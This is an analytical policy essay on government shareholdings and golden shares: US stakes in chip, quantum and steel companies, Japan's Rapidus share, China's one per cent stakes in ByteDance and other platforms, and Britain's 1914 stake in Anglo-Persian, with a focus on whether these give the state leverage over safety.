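In July, Commerce signed letters of intent with seven chip-technology companies for $874 million. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the largest sum, up to $300 million, would again go to GlobalFoundries, this time to put optical connections beside AI processors. Kepler is to receive up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, Multibeam up to $140 million for ways to stack and wire chips together, and Extropic $75 million for processors that use natural heat fluctuations to save energy. The remaining $114 million is for Thintronics,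 OBSIDIA and Aeluma. *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026), by the trade-policy monitor Global Trade Alert, rates all seven stakes "likely harmful", the monitor's label for measures that probably discriminate against foreign business.

Both sets of letters are preliminary, but the department had completed a few other deals by mid-July. The largest was $500 million for SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new materials.

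GAO's main criticism concerns what these investments replaced. Congress had set aside $11 billion for chip research, including a national centre with shared laboratories. Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of the earlier awards, most of it meant for the centre's operator, Natcast, arguing that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. By then, 200 companies and academic institutions had joined the centre. A small chip designer that might have used its equipment will instead see public money go to individual companies, possibly including its competitors. Commerce plans to run a new centre itself, but GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

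The same audit found that Commerce has not renewed the charter of the committee of outside experts that was supposed to advise it on semiconductor research. Commerce is therefore buying into highly technical companies with less expert help than Congress intended. The audit also found that since April 2026 Commerce has been able to invest in a company without tying the money to a particular research project. Project conditions were the main thing Commerce gave up at Intel, and in these newer investments it may not impose them at all.

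### What the published terms cover

| Company | Agency | Size | Type of security | Board or information rights | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials | Defense | $400 million, and up to $350 million more | Convertible preferred stock and a warrant | Consent over foreign directors and certain share and asset deals | American supply of rare earth magnets |
| L3Harris Missile Solutions | Defense | $1 billion | Convertible preferred security and warrants | No board seats | More rocket motors |
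| IBM | Commerce | $1 billion planned | Minority stake, type not announced | None announced; "non-controlling" | Factory for quantum wafers |
| GlobalFoundries | Commerce | Up to $675 million planned, in two awards | As for IBM | As for IBM | Quantum factory; optical links for AI chips |
| Seven other quantum companies | Commerce | Up to $638 million planned | As for IBM | As for IBM | Solving engineering problems in rival designs |
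| Six other chip-technology companies | Commerce | Up to $574 million planned | As for IBM | As for IBM | Memory, packaging, materials and new processors |
| SandboxAQ | Commerce | $500 million awarded | As for IBM | As for IBM | New materials for chipmaking |

None of the announced terms gives the government, as a shareholder, a say in how a company tests its products for danger or what customers may do with them. L3Harris (2026) warned investors that materials used in making rocket motors could ignite or explode, but the announced terms of the missile deal do not make the department's investment depend on how the plants guard against this, even though the money is meant to increase their output. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects data today, and Commerce has announced engineering goals for the quantum companies but no rule about who may use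 the results.

A few terms relate more closely to safety. SandboxAQ's award pays it to look for substitutes for PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in chip factories. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ* specifies that the substitutes should not bring new risks of toxicity or of building up in living things. OBSIDIA's $34 million is for ways to detect counterfeit or malicious components in electronics. MP's ban on certain customers limits who can use its products. GAO reports that some CHIPS Act agreements encourage companies to share information about security threats with the FBI, and that Commerce works with the Justice Department to watch for such threats among the companies it funds.

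Commerce could have put all these terms into a grant or purchase contract. SandboxAQ must look for safer chemicals because the department is paying for the research, and the shares would not let officials require the work if the company lost interest after the money ran out. SandboxAQ is the closest to an AI developer among these companies, but the announced terms don't cover the testing or release of its AI models.

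### Owner, customer and licensing authority

When a government buys from a company it partly owns, its interests as a customer and as a shareholder often coincide. If the Pentagon owns part of a motor company, it wants the motors to work for both reasons. The interests diverge when a batch fails inspection shortly before the company goes public. As a customer, the Pentagon should reject the batch, but as a shareholder it would prefer that the news not come out before the offering. It can refuse faulty motors because it is the customer, and owning shares gives it a reason to hesitate.

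Export licensing creates a sharper conflict because the Commerce Department's CHIPS offices take the stakes, while its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips and quantum equipment companies may export. Refusing a licence could lose the department money, as at Intel. If Commerce lets a company it partly owns sell a sensitive machine abroad but rejects a similar request from a rival, the rival will suspect favouritism even if the officials had good reasons.

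The government can acquire such a conflict without buying any shares. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported that Nvidia's part of the deal covered the H20, which is less powerful than its best chip. On $1 billion of sales, the government would receive $150 million. If it had instead owned 10% of a company that kept half of those sales as profit, its share of the profit would have been $50 million, which it would have received in cash only if the company paid it out. The licence fee therefore gave officials a stronger financial reason to approve exports than a typical stake would have.

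Officials defended the sales on strategic grounds. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent wanted to keep the Chinese company Huawei from supplying other countries' digital infrastructure, as Fortune (2025) reported. These reasons support granting the licences but do not explain why the government should charge for them. Taking 15% of the price does not reduce any danger the chips pose, and if they are safe to sell, the fee is a tax on a harmless export.

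Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar objection in Fortune (2025). He called the payment an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, and predicted that it would not last. He warned that if it did, the government might loosen export controls to raise revenue, a step he compared to cutting the defence budget.

Scissors was right that the arrangement would need a different legal form, but the administration then asked for more. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that it had previously kept out of the country, in return for 25% of the sales. The following month Trump imposed a 25% tariff to collect the money from Nvidia and AMD. *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026) cites industry executives who said he chose a tariff to protect the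 scheme from legal challenges. The Constitution bans export taxes but allows import duties, so the government can avoid the ban by collecting the tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China. TechSpot described the result as a restriction turned into a revenue stream. An administration that later wanted to stop these sales for security reasons would have to give up that revenue.

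## Golden shares in US Steel and Rapidus

The Pentagon gained the power to forbid certain decisions at MP Materials when it invested $400 million in the company. The federal government invested nothing in US Steel and owns no ordinary shares in it, but it can stop the company from closing a plant because it holds a single golden share. Britain has long used golden shares in oil, aerospace and defence companies, but the US government had never held one before 2025. In February 2026, the Japanese government acquired a golden share in the chipmaker Rapidus, on top of a large cash investment.

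### How a merger review produced the US Steel share

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, offered to buy US Steel in December 2023 for $55 a share, 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union, President Biden and his challenger Trump all opposed the sale. CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security, decided that the sale was a threat but could not agree on a remedy. It left the matter to Biden, who blocked the sale in January 2025. The companies then went to court, Japan's prime minister and congressional Republicans lobbied Trump, and in April he ordered a new review, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*.

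*Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) explains that on 13 June 2025 Trump agreed to lift the ban if the companies signed a national security agreement. Nippon promised to invest $11 billion in US Steel by 2028, and US Steel promised to maintain its American production capacity and put US citizens in key management posts. The government also received the golden share, which lets it appoint one director and veto certain decisions. The takeover closed on 18 June.

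The government could demand all this because it had the power to block a nearly $15 billion sale that both companies badly wanted. It could have obtained much of it without a golden share. According to The Sun (Malaysia), Nippon had offered in September 2024 to give US Steel's board an American majority, with three independent directors. The law firm Cravath notes that the government had often made its approval of foreign purchases conditional on board and veto rights, and that the golden share was new.

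The share also seems to have a firmer legal basis than the Intel stake. Congress expressly allowed the government to impose conditions on foreign takeovers, and courts may not review the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. The *Harvard Law Review* article concludes that a legal challenge would probably fail. But this law gives the president power over an American company only when a foreigner is trying to buy it.

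### What US Steel may not do without consent

The security agreement is confidential, but US Steel also wrote the vetoes into its corporate charter, which is public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article of the charter as it stood in June 2025.

| Subject | Needs the government's consent | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035 | "Temporary idling", or a closure forced by events outside the company's control |
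| Investment | Reducing, waiving or delaying the investments listed in the charter | Spending more than it promised |
| Identity | Changing the company's name, moving its head office from Pittsburgh or incorporating abroad | Reorganising departments |
| Pay | Cutting base salaries before 18 June 2030 | Raising pay |
| Prices | Selling at an average of more than 15% below a market index over six months | Any higher price |
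| Purchases of companies | Any sizeable purchase of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | Other purchases |
| Raw materials and steel | Major changes in how it obtains them in the United States | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |
| Japanese state aid | Direct financial help | Commercial loans from state-linked lenders, and help with research in Japan |
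| Trade | Failing to follow federal recommendations on trade actions | |
| The charter | Amending it | Changes that the security agreement provides for |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's public summary of the terms, reported in Fortune (2025), also lists moving production or jobs out of the United States. The charter article does not list this separately, though its rules on plants would prevent much of it. Neither version stops US Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, which was the union's main fear about the sale.

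While Trump is president, US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House told reporters that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump. If the charter stays as it was in June 2025, his successor will have no personal veto but can presumably direct the two departments. Techdirt objects that a real security measure would have given control to expert agencies from the start.

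Trump delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), dated 20 November. He also appointed David Shapiro to US Steel's board. Shapiro is the Commerce lawyer who had phoned Intel with the government's offer three months earlier. According to the letter, the purpose of the golden share is to oversee the company and make sure its American plants keep operating.

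### The dispute over Granite City

Granite City Works, in Illinois near St Louis, makes rolls of sheet steel. US Steel shut down one of the plant's two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023. The plant then processed steel slabs from elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 the company told the local union that it would stop sending slabs at the end of October, according to NPR Illinois' *U.S. Steel will stop processing at Granite City Works after October* (2025). The company wanted to concentrate on its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. The roughly 800 workers would keep their jobs and pay, and would maintain the mill so it could restart, according to AP's *US Steel to end steel production at Illinois plant but no layoffs* (2025).

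On 19 September US Steel reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely". Three days later the White House announced that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that Lutnick had delivered the message. US Steel declined to discuss the claim. The *Harvard Law Review* article describes the episode as a veto that saved 800 jobs. However, the White House spoke only of a threat, and the company had already promised not to lay anyone off.

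The veto may not have covered US Steel's plan. The charter lets the company idle a plant temporarily, and keeping a mill fully staffed and ready to restart looked much like temporary idling. The company said it was complying with the agreement, while the union accused it of trying to "wiggle out" of Nippon's commitments. US Steel backed down, so no court had to decide whether the veto applied.

The administration could also have hurt US Steel by weakening the 50% tariff that protected it from foreign steel. Lutnick's department enforces the steel tariffs, and in a statement declining to discuss the dispute, US Steel called the administration "a great friend to the American steel industry". But there is no public evidence that anyone mentioned tariffs. The threatened veto is the best explanation for the reversal, since the White House cited it and US Steel pointed to no change in its business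 during those two weeks. Still, a company that depended less on the government's goodwill might have gone to court over the meaning of "temporary".

US Steel said only that it had found "a solution". Craig McKey, the local union's president, suggested to Bauer (2025), a reporter for St Louis Public Radio, that the company had either dropped a customer it had promised the slabs to or imported steel despite the tariff. Either way, the company would have borne the cost of the government's wish to keep the mill running.

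In December 2025 US Steel began to restart one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. The government could not have used its veto to require this, because the charter covers closing plants, not reopening furnaces. In *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (U.S. Steel, 2025), the company credited "several months" of studying customer demand. If demand was already recovering in September, giving in to Lutnick may have cost the company less than it seemed. After the veto over closing Granite City expires in June 2027, the company can shut the plant without the government's consent.

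### Rapidus and the shares that can gain votes

Rapidus, based in Tokyo, is building a factory on Japan's northern island of Hokkaido. It aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, one of the industry's most advanced generations, by fiscal 2027. In April 2025, Japan's parliament amended a law on information processing to let the state invest in the company. In July 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government to Demand "Golden Share" in Semiconductor Firm Rapidus* reported that the government would make a golden share a condition of investing.

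The Japanese government invested its first 100 billion yen in Rapidus in February 2026 through a state body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, alongside 167.6 billion yen from 32 companies (Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026)). The private investors include Sony, Toyota and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware. In June the government added 150 billion yen, which made it by far the largest investor. It also plans to give Rapidus 631.5 billion yen in subsidies, two and a half times what it has paid for its shares (Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026)).

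Asia Business Daily describes three types of government holding: ordinary voting shares, shares that have no votes unless the business deteriorates, and the golden share. The government normally limits itself to 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus so that private shareholders run the company. If Rapidus gets into financial trouble, the government can raise its share of the votes to as much as 60%, according to The Nation Thailand. That maximum was 40% before the June investment.

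The amounts invested give a rough estimate of how much private support the government needs to put its own candidate on the board. If every investor paid the same price and each share represents 100 million yen, the government has 2,500 shares and the 32 companies have 1,676 voting shares. For the government to hold 11.5% of the votes, about 218 of its shares must be voting shares and the other 2,282 non-voting. That makes 1,894 votes in all, so the government needs at least 948 for a majority. Beyond its own votes, it needs about 730 from the companies, or 44% of the companies' votes.

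If Rapidus ran short of money and the government converted its non-voting shares, the government would have 2,500 of 4,176 votes, or 60%, and could choose the directors without any private support. The companies' share of the votes would fall from 88.5% to 40%, even though none of them had sold any shares. If the government had invested only its first 100 billion yen, conversion would have given it 1,000 of 2,676 votes, or 37%, and it would still have needed private support to choose the directors. Even with 60%, it would need some private support for a merger or a change to the company's articles, which normally require two thirds of the votes under Japanese law.

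The golden share applies whether or not Rapidus is in trouble. It gives the government a veto over important decisions such as the appointment of directors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025), and Asia Business Daily describes it as a veto over shareholders' resolutions. The government could therefore stop a merger with a foreign chipmaker, which shareholders would have to approve. It could also reject candidates for the board until the other shareholders proposed someone it trusted. It probably cannot veto decisions that managers make without a shareholders' vote, such as which customers to accept, how to protect chip designs from theft, or whether to check finished chips for tampering.

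A conversion would let the government choose directors who could order managers to run such checks, rather than only veto decisions. But the reported trigger for conversion is financial, so if a thief stole Rapidus's most valuable designs and the company stayed solvent, the government would still have 11.5% of the votes. The minister in charge, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that "must succeed". The arrangement suits that aim because it lets the government take over the company if it is failing and otherwise leaves the business to private owners.

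### Blocking a decision and requiring an action

A veto works well when the government wants to keep a plant open or a company in domestic hands, because it only has to refuse consent to a change. It doesn't help when managers never plan a safety test, because there is no proposal to refuse. Under US Steel's charter, anything the company does in breach of the vetoes is "null and void", so a court can treat an unauthorised sale as if it had never taken place. That remedy doesn't cover a failure to run a test.

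On 11 August 2025, less than two months after US Steel issued the golden share, an explosion at its Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, killed two people and injured eleven. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) found that workers had been using pressurised water to clean a cast-iron gas valve made in 1953. They had cleaned valves this way for at least three years without a written procedure. The pressure burst the valve, and the escaping gas exploded beneath control rooms and a break room less than 20 feet above the pipes.

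The government had held the share for only eight weeks and had not yet appointed its director, so the explosion is not evidence of how well it used its rights. But US Steel did not need the president's consent for any of the decisions behind the accident, such as keeping an old valve, cleaning it without a procedure or putting a break room above a gas pipe. A government director could have asked about these decisions, and Shapiro now can, though Nippon, as the sole owner, can ensure that the other directors outvote him. Shapiro is a lawyer, and his appointment letter is about keeping the plants open.

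The vetoes could even hinder safety. If Clairton counts as a production site under the charter, as it presumably does, US Steel cannot close it permanently before 2035 without the government's consent, even if its managers conclude that they cannot make it safe. They would also need consent to postpone a promised investment and spend the money on urgent repairs. The government would probably agree to that, but consent for a closure would be harder to get because closing the plant would go against the stated purpose of the golden share. In June 2026 US Steel announced up to $2.5 billion of upgrades to its plants around Pittsburgh, including a new rolling mill to replace one that is 87 years old (Dufalla, 2026, *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades*). New equipment may well be safer, but the company said it wanted the mill to make products that it can't now make competitively.

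Other federal agencies had more direct powers over Clairton, though not very strong ones. The federal workplace safety regulator cited US Steel for nine serious violations and fined it $118,214, less than 0.25% of the property damage, and the company appealed (Spotlight PA, 2026). The Chemical Safety Board recommended a written procedure for cleaning the valves and a review of the buildings' locations, but it can neither impose fines nor compel the company to act. The administration had meanwhile postponed new rules on hazardous air pollution (Insurance Journal, 2025). The golden share could make up for weak regulation only if the same administration wanted to be stricter as a shareholder than it was as a regulator.

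A veto can be written to require a company to act, and US Steel's charter contains two examples. The company may not reduce or delay its listed investments without the government's consent, so the government can enforce Nippon's promise to spend money by refusing that consent. It also may not "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions, which amounts to a power to give orders on that subject. A charter could similarly forbid a company to cancel an agreed programme of safety tests or to ignore a safety agency's recommendations. Such a clause would be a duty accepted by the company in the form of a golden share, and the government would have to negotiate it in advance.

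### Trading a veto for a promise

A government might still get its safety test by consenting to something else on the list in return. The *Harvard Law Review* article counts this kind of continuing negotiation as one advantage of a golden share over fixed rules. Veto power led to positive commitments in the 2025 takeover, when Nippon raised its investment guarantees to get the sale approved.

Suppose US Steel could save $80 million by closing an old rolling mill, and the government will consent only if the company spends $30 million on moving Clairton's control rooms away from the gas pipes. US Steel should accept, because it would still be $50 million better off. But the government would have to let the mill close, and judging by Trump's letter, it cares more about keeping mills open than about control rooms. The government also has nothing to trade in a year when US Steel doesn't want to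 do anything that requires its consent. Some people have proposed golden shares for AI companies, where a veto over product releases would give the government a chance to bargain much more often.

US Steel's promise to do the work at Clairton also needs its own penalty, set out in a contract that officials can enforce. Once the mill has closed, the government can no longer threaten to keep it open, so if the company then delays the work, officials would have to rely on that contract, much as a funder does.

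The steelworkers' contract talks in 2026 suggest that outsiders can use a veto in bargaining too. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law that the golden share gives the union leverage on matters that are usually hard to bargain over, because the company has already accepted limits on moving jobs overseas. But he called it "a wild card" in the hands of a president who is not committed to unions. Other labour experts in the article, which Portside republished as *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), thought the limits might make US Steel more reluctant to agree to higher wages and better health care, since it can no longer adjust its investments freely if business turns bad. A company might resist expensive safety promises for the same reason.

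The government will seldom have as much bargaining power as it did in June 2025, when it could still block the takeover. It could have asked for an independent safety review of every plant, with deadlines for repairs, but the terms that the companies and Lutnick made public don't include one.

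## China's one per cent stakes in internet companies

A state-linked Chinese fund buys about 1% of one of an internet company's Chinese subsidiaries and gets special rights with the stake. These stakes are officially called "special management shares", though the press usually calls them golden shares. Like the golden share in US Steel, they let the government veto changes that the company wants to make, but they also put an official on the board with power over what the company's users can read and watch.

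Xi Jinping, China's leader, proposed the idea in 2013 as a way for the state to own less. Sayari, a corporate-data company, explains that a government fund would take a small minority stake in a large media company, which could then grow with private and foreign money while the state kept some influence. State bodies have commonly used such stakes in private news and content companies since 2015, according to a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times (2023). In 2016 the media regulator advised these bodies to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

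### The stake in ByteDance

ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao. In April 2021 it sold 1% of a subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, to a company called WangTouZhongWen. According to the buyer's registration filing, cited by NDTV, its three state owners are a subsidiary of China National Radio, the Beijing Cultural Investment Development Group and the China Internet Investment Fund. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, set up the fund with the finance ministry in 2016. Yang and Goh (2021) report that the fund aims to manage 100 billion yuan, so it could afford much larger stakes.

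The state buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its 1% stake in the ByteDance subsidiary. According to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, the subsidiary was raising its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan at the time. The price was 1% of the new total, so the state paid only the face value of its shares. A commercial investor would presumably have had to pay far more for 1% of the company that held the licences for Douyin and Toutiao.

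ByteDance limited the stake's reach. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) reports that the company negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing subsidiary rather than the holding company, which also owns the overseas businesses. ByteDance responded to the news that the subsidiary dealt only with some of its video and information platforms in China (Euronews, 2021). It later renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service to distance its products abroad from the Chinese business and the state's director.

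That director was Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the regulator's division for supervising online commentary. He took one of three seats on the subsidiary's board. The Financial Times saw the company's charter, and the account in The Irish Times describes his powers:

- Wu has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits.
- He votes on the choice of the top three executives and on their pay.
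- The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in effect its chief censor.
- He may chair a "content safety committee" or choose who does.
- The board must meet at least once a quarter, and also whenever he proposes it.

The other two directors can outvote Wu on some business questions, but the charter requires Wu's approval to change the editor. If they wanted to replace a strict editor with a more lenient one, Wu could block them.

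The stake meets all five conditions for influence when the aim is to control political content. Wu gets information as a director, has a right that covers the key decision, and knows the subject from his previous job. The state he represents cares a great deal about the result, and as far as the reported terms show, he has not promised his vote to anyone. None of the American stakes comes close to meeting all five conditions for a safety practice.

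### Later stakes in other companies

The state had made a similar deal with Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, a year before ByteDance's, and others followed.

| Company | Subsidiary | Date | State buyer | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | April 2020 | Company owned by the China Internet Investment Fund | One of three directors |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | WangTouZhongWen | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief; content committee |
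| Kuaishou | Its main company in China | 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | January 2023 | Company under the regulator's investment fund | A new director joined as part of the deal |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | October 2023 | Company owned by the China Internet Investment Fund | Unclear |

People involved in the Alibaba deal told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on the group's video service, Youku, and its web browser. Inquirer's *China acquires ‘golden shares’ in two Alibaba units* (2023) reported that the state had bought into a second Alibaba subsidiary in the previous four months and was extending such deals from media companies to companies that hold large amounts of data. According to Ye, the 1% stake at Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, cost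 600,000 yuan, or about $82,000.

The rights vary from deal to deal. ThePrint says that the stakes "sometimes" come with a board seat, and that they give the government access to data and let it monitor the companies' business. Only the ByteDance charter is known in any detail, so the state's director at Alibaba or Tencent may not have the same veto over the editor.

### Where the control comes from

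The state already had most of its control over the media company before it paid 2 million yuan for a stake. The *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated by DigiChina, require a licence, valid for three years, to publish, reprint or host news online. Each company must appoint an editor-in-chief who is responsible for all its news content, and register that person with the regulator. It must also report new features that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so that officials can assess them.

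Fines under these rules are at most 30,000 yuan, which is negligible for a company of ByteDance's size. Officials can punish a company more severely by stopping it from updating its news or refusing to renew its licence.

The special management shares are part of this licensing system. Under Article 6 of the rules, online news providers that meet certain conditions "shall be subject to" these shares, and the regulator decides the details. A company that needs its licence renewed would find it very hard to refuse to sell 1% of a subsidiary to the regulator's fund.

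The Communist Party also influences companies without going through their boards. Wu's job at the regulator included visiting companies around China and leading study sessions on the Party and Xi, The Irish Times reports. The state can also punish companies in which it owns no stake. In the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, it imposed heavy fines and blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. The state took more small stakes as fines became rarer, which suggests that officials saw the stakes as a more routine way to get what they had been getting through punishment.

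Still, the companies acted as if the shares mattered, bargaining over who would hold them and in which part of the business. Tencent pressed for a government body from its home city, Shenzhen, to hold its 1% instead of the Beijing fund, and executives at the video company Bilibili wanted a buyer from Shanghai. ByteDance made sure the state got no stake in its holding company.

The ByteDance charter indicates what the share adds. Registration identifies the editor to the regulator, but the charter also lets Wu keep an editor the company wants to dismiss. A director can hear about a new product while it is still being planned, whereas an inspector may not see it until it is in use. Wu can also settle a disagreement at a board meeting, without a public penalty that frightens investors.

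On balance, ByteDance obeys because of licensing and the threat of punishment, and the state's one per cent stake makes supervision quicker and more detailed. A government without those powers could negotiate the same clause about the editor, but a company that broke it would risk only a lawsuit.

### Evidence of what changed

The evidence for this account is a charter, a set of rules and a few well-reported cases. No published study appears to have measured whether the platforms removed more posts or changed their policies after selling the shares.

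Because the deals took place at different times, a researcher could compare deletions on Weibo before and after April 2020 with those on Kuaishou, which did not sell its share until 2022. But the state was tightening its control of the whole industry in those years, and it may have started with the platforms that worried it most. If Weibo's deletions rose faster, the cause could be the share, the crackdown or whatever had drawn the state's attention to Weibo.

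Share prices don't settle the matter either. Investors first sold when news of the planned stakes broke in January 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Fall After Report Beijing Taking Golden Shares* (2023). But Alibaba's shares rose 3.4% in New York on 13 January, which Music Business Worldwide attributed to relief that the crackdown was easing. Investors were reacting to both the stakes and the apparent easing. The effect of the stake alone would be hard to detect in any case, because Alibaba's media business brought in only about 4% of its revenue. If that business also made up 4% of Alibaba's value, and tighter censorship destroyed a quarter of it, Alibaba's shares would fall by 1%, as they might on an ordinary day.

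### Political content and protection from harm

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and officials use it for both controlling information and preventing accidents. The committee that Wu may chair deals with content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2017 rules for assessing new technology in online news (*互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*) rate a feature by its effect on public opinion, its capacity to mobilise people and the content risks that follow from these. A feature that helped users organise a protest would presumably rate high, while one that gave a few people wrong and possibly fatal advice about their medicines could rate low.

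Some control of content protects people. Wu's committee could tell the platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements or videos of dangerous stunts. The 2017 rules also forbid platforms to leak or sell the identity data they collect from users. But this ban applies to every platform the rules cover, including those in which the state has no stake.

The same control can make people less safe. The rules count reports and comments on "sudden social incidents" as news. After a chemical leak, an editor who depends on a state official's approval may well remove witnesses' reports, and residents would lose a warning.

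AI models pose the same two kinds of risk. A model can refuse to discuss Chinese politics and still help someone make a biological weapon. ByteDance now develops AI models as well as running media platforms. A director with Wu's say over business strategy might be able to ask how ByteDance tests its models. But Wu's reported veto covers the choice of an editor, and the other two directors could probably outvote him on the release of a model.

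### The chip fund and DeepSeek

The Chinese state invests far more when it wants to build an industry. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys large stakes in chip companies so that China can make more of its own chips. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, so a small stake bought at face value would not help a company build one. ByteDance, by contrast, did not need the state's 2 million yuan. The Big Fund is therefore much closer in purpose to the American stakes in Intel and the quantum companies than to the special management shares.

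State money has also spread through the rest of the technology industry. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that this has started a debate about how to balance risk and innovation.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, took outside money for the first time in June 2026. Many expected the Big Fund to lead the investment, but the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself so that he would continue to direct the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). At a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, the other investors got roughly 7.5% between them for their 30 billion. A filing by a luggage maker that had invested in DeepSeek through a fund implies a lower valuation of 351 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese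 filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that valuation, the other investors' share would still be only about 8.5%.

State-owned companies joined DeepSeek's second funding round in November. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list two state-owned telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom. The investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money, so it indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek, worth 8.2 billion yuan at the new valuation of 615.5 billion yuan.

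China Mobile holds a slightly larger percentage of DeepSeek than the state's fund and its partners bought of ByteDance's subsidiary, and paid about 4,000 times as much, but it may have much less influence. The partnership's manager would normally cast its votes, so China Mobile may not vote on DeepSeek's affairs at all. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms, and there are no reports that any state investor received a board seat, a right to review content or a say over how the company tests and releases its models.

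No special management share in DeepSeek is publicly known, but the state could still ask for one. ByteDance's subsidiary was already nine years old when it sold a 1% stake in itself.

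## Britain's state shares in oil, aerospace and defence companies

In May 1914 the British government agreed to buy a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. Either of the government's two directors could veto any decision of the board. At ByteDance's subsidiary, by contrast, the company's two directors can outvote the Chinese state's director on many business questions. Britain remained a shareholder in BP until 1987. By then it was also selling other state companies, and in some of them it kept a single "special share", the usual British name for a golden share.

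### The veto over Anglo-Persian

The Royal Navy was changing from coal to oil, and Britain produced very little oil of its own. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had the right to look for oil in three-quarters of Persia, now Iran, but had nearly run out of money (Henry, 2021, *Petroleum, Politics, and Persuasion*). In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked the House of Commons to pay for shares in the company. According to a Press Association report of his speech, he argued that the wells could supply the navy for many years, that Shell would otherwise take over Anglo-Persian, and that the purchase would let the government control the price of oil fuel.

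According to The Spectator (1914), the government was buying £2 million of ordinary shares, £1,000 of preference shares and £199,000 of debentures (a kind of loan). This was 46% of the company's total capital of £4.8 million, but it gave the government a majority of the shares because some of that capital was debt. Henry puts the holding at 51%, while Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* gives 53%.

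The chancellor told Parliament that the Treasury and the Admiralty each nominated one director (Hansard, 1918). Either director could veto any resolution of the board or its committees. *Oil for British Navy*, a July 1914 newspaper report, adds that the veto extended to the company's subsidiaries. The other directors could appeal only to the Treasury and the Admiralty.

On 20 May 1914, the date of the agreement, the Treasury wrote to the company about how it would use this power. Hansard (1929) prints the letter in full. The Treasury refused to limit the veto in law, but gave an assurance that it would use it only for "matters of general policy", such as:

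- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in the company's status
- new exploitation and the sites of wells
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with others, that might endanger the navy's supply

It also promised to interfere in ordinary business as little as these aims allowed and to respect the company's financial interests, in which the government now had a large stake, but the assurance was not binding.

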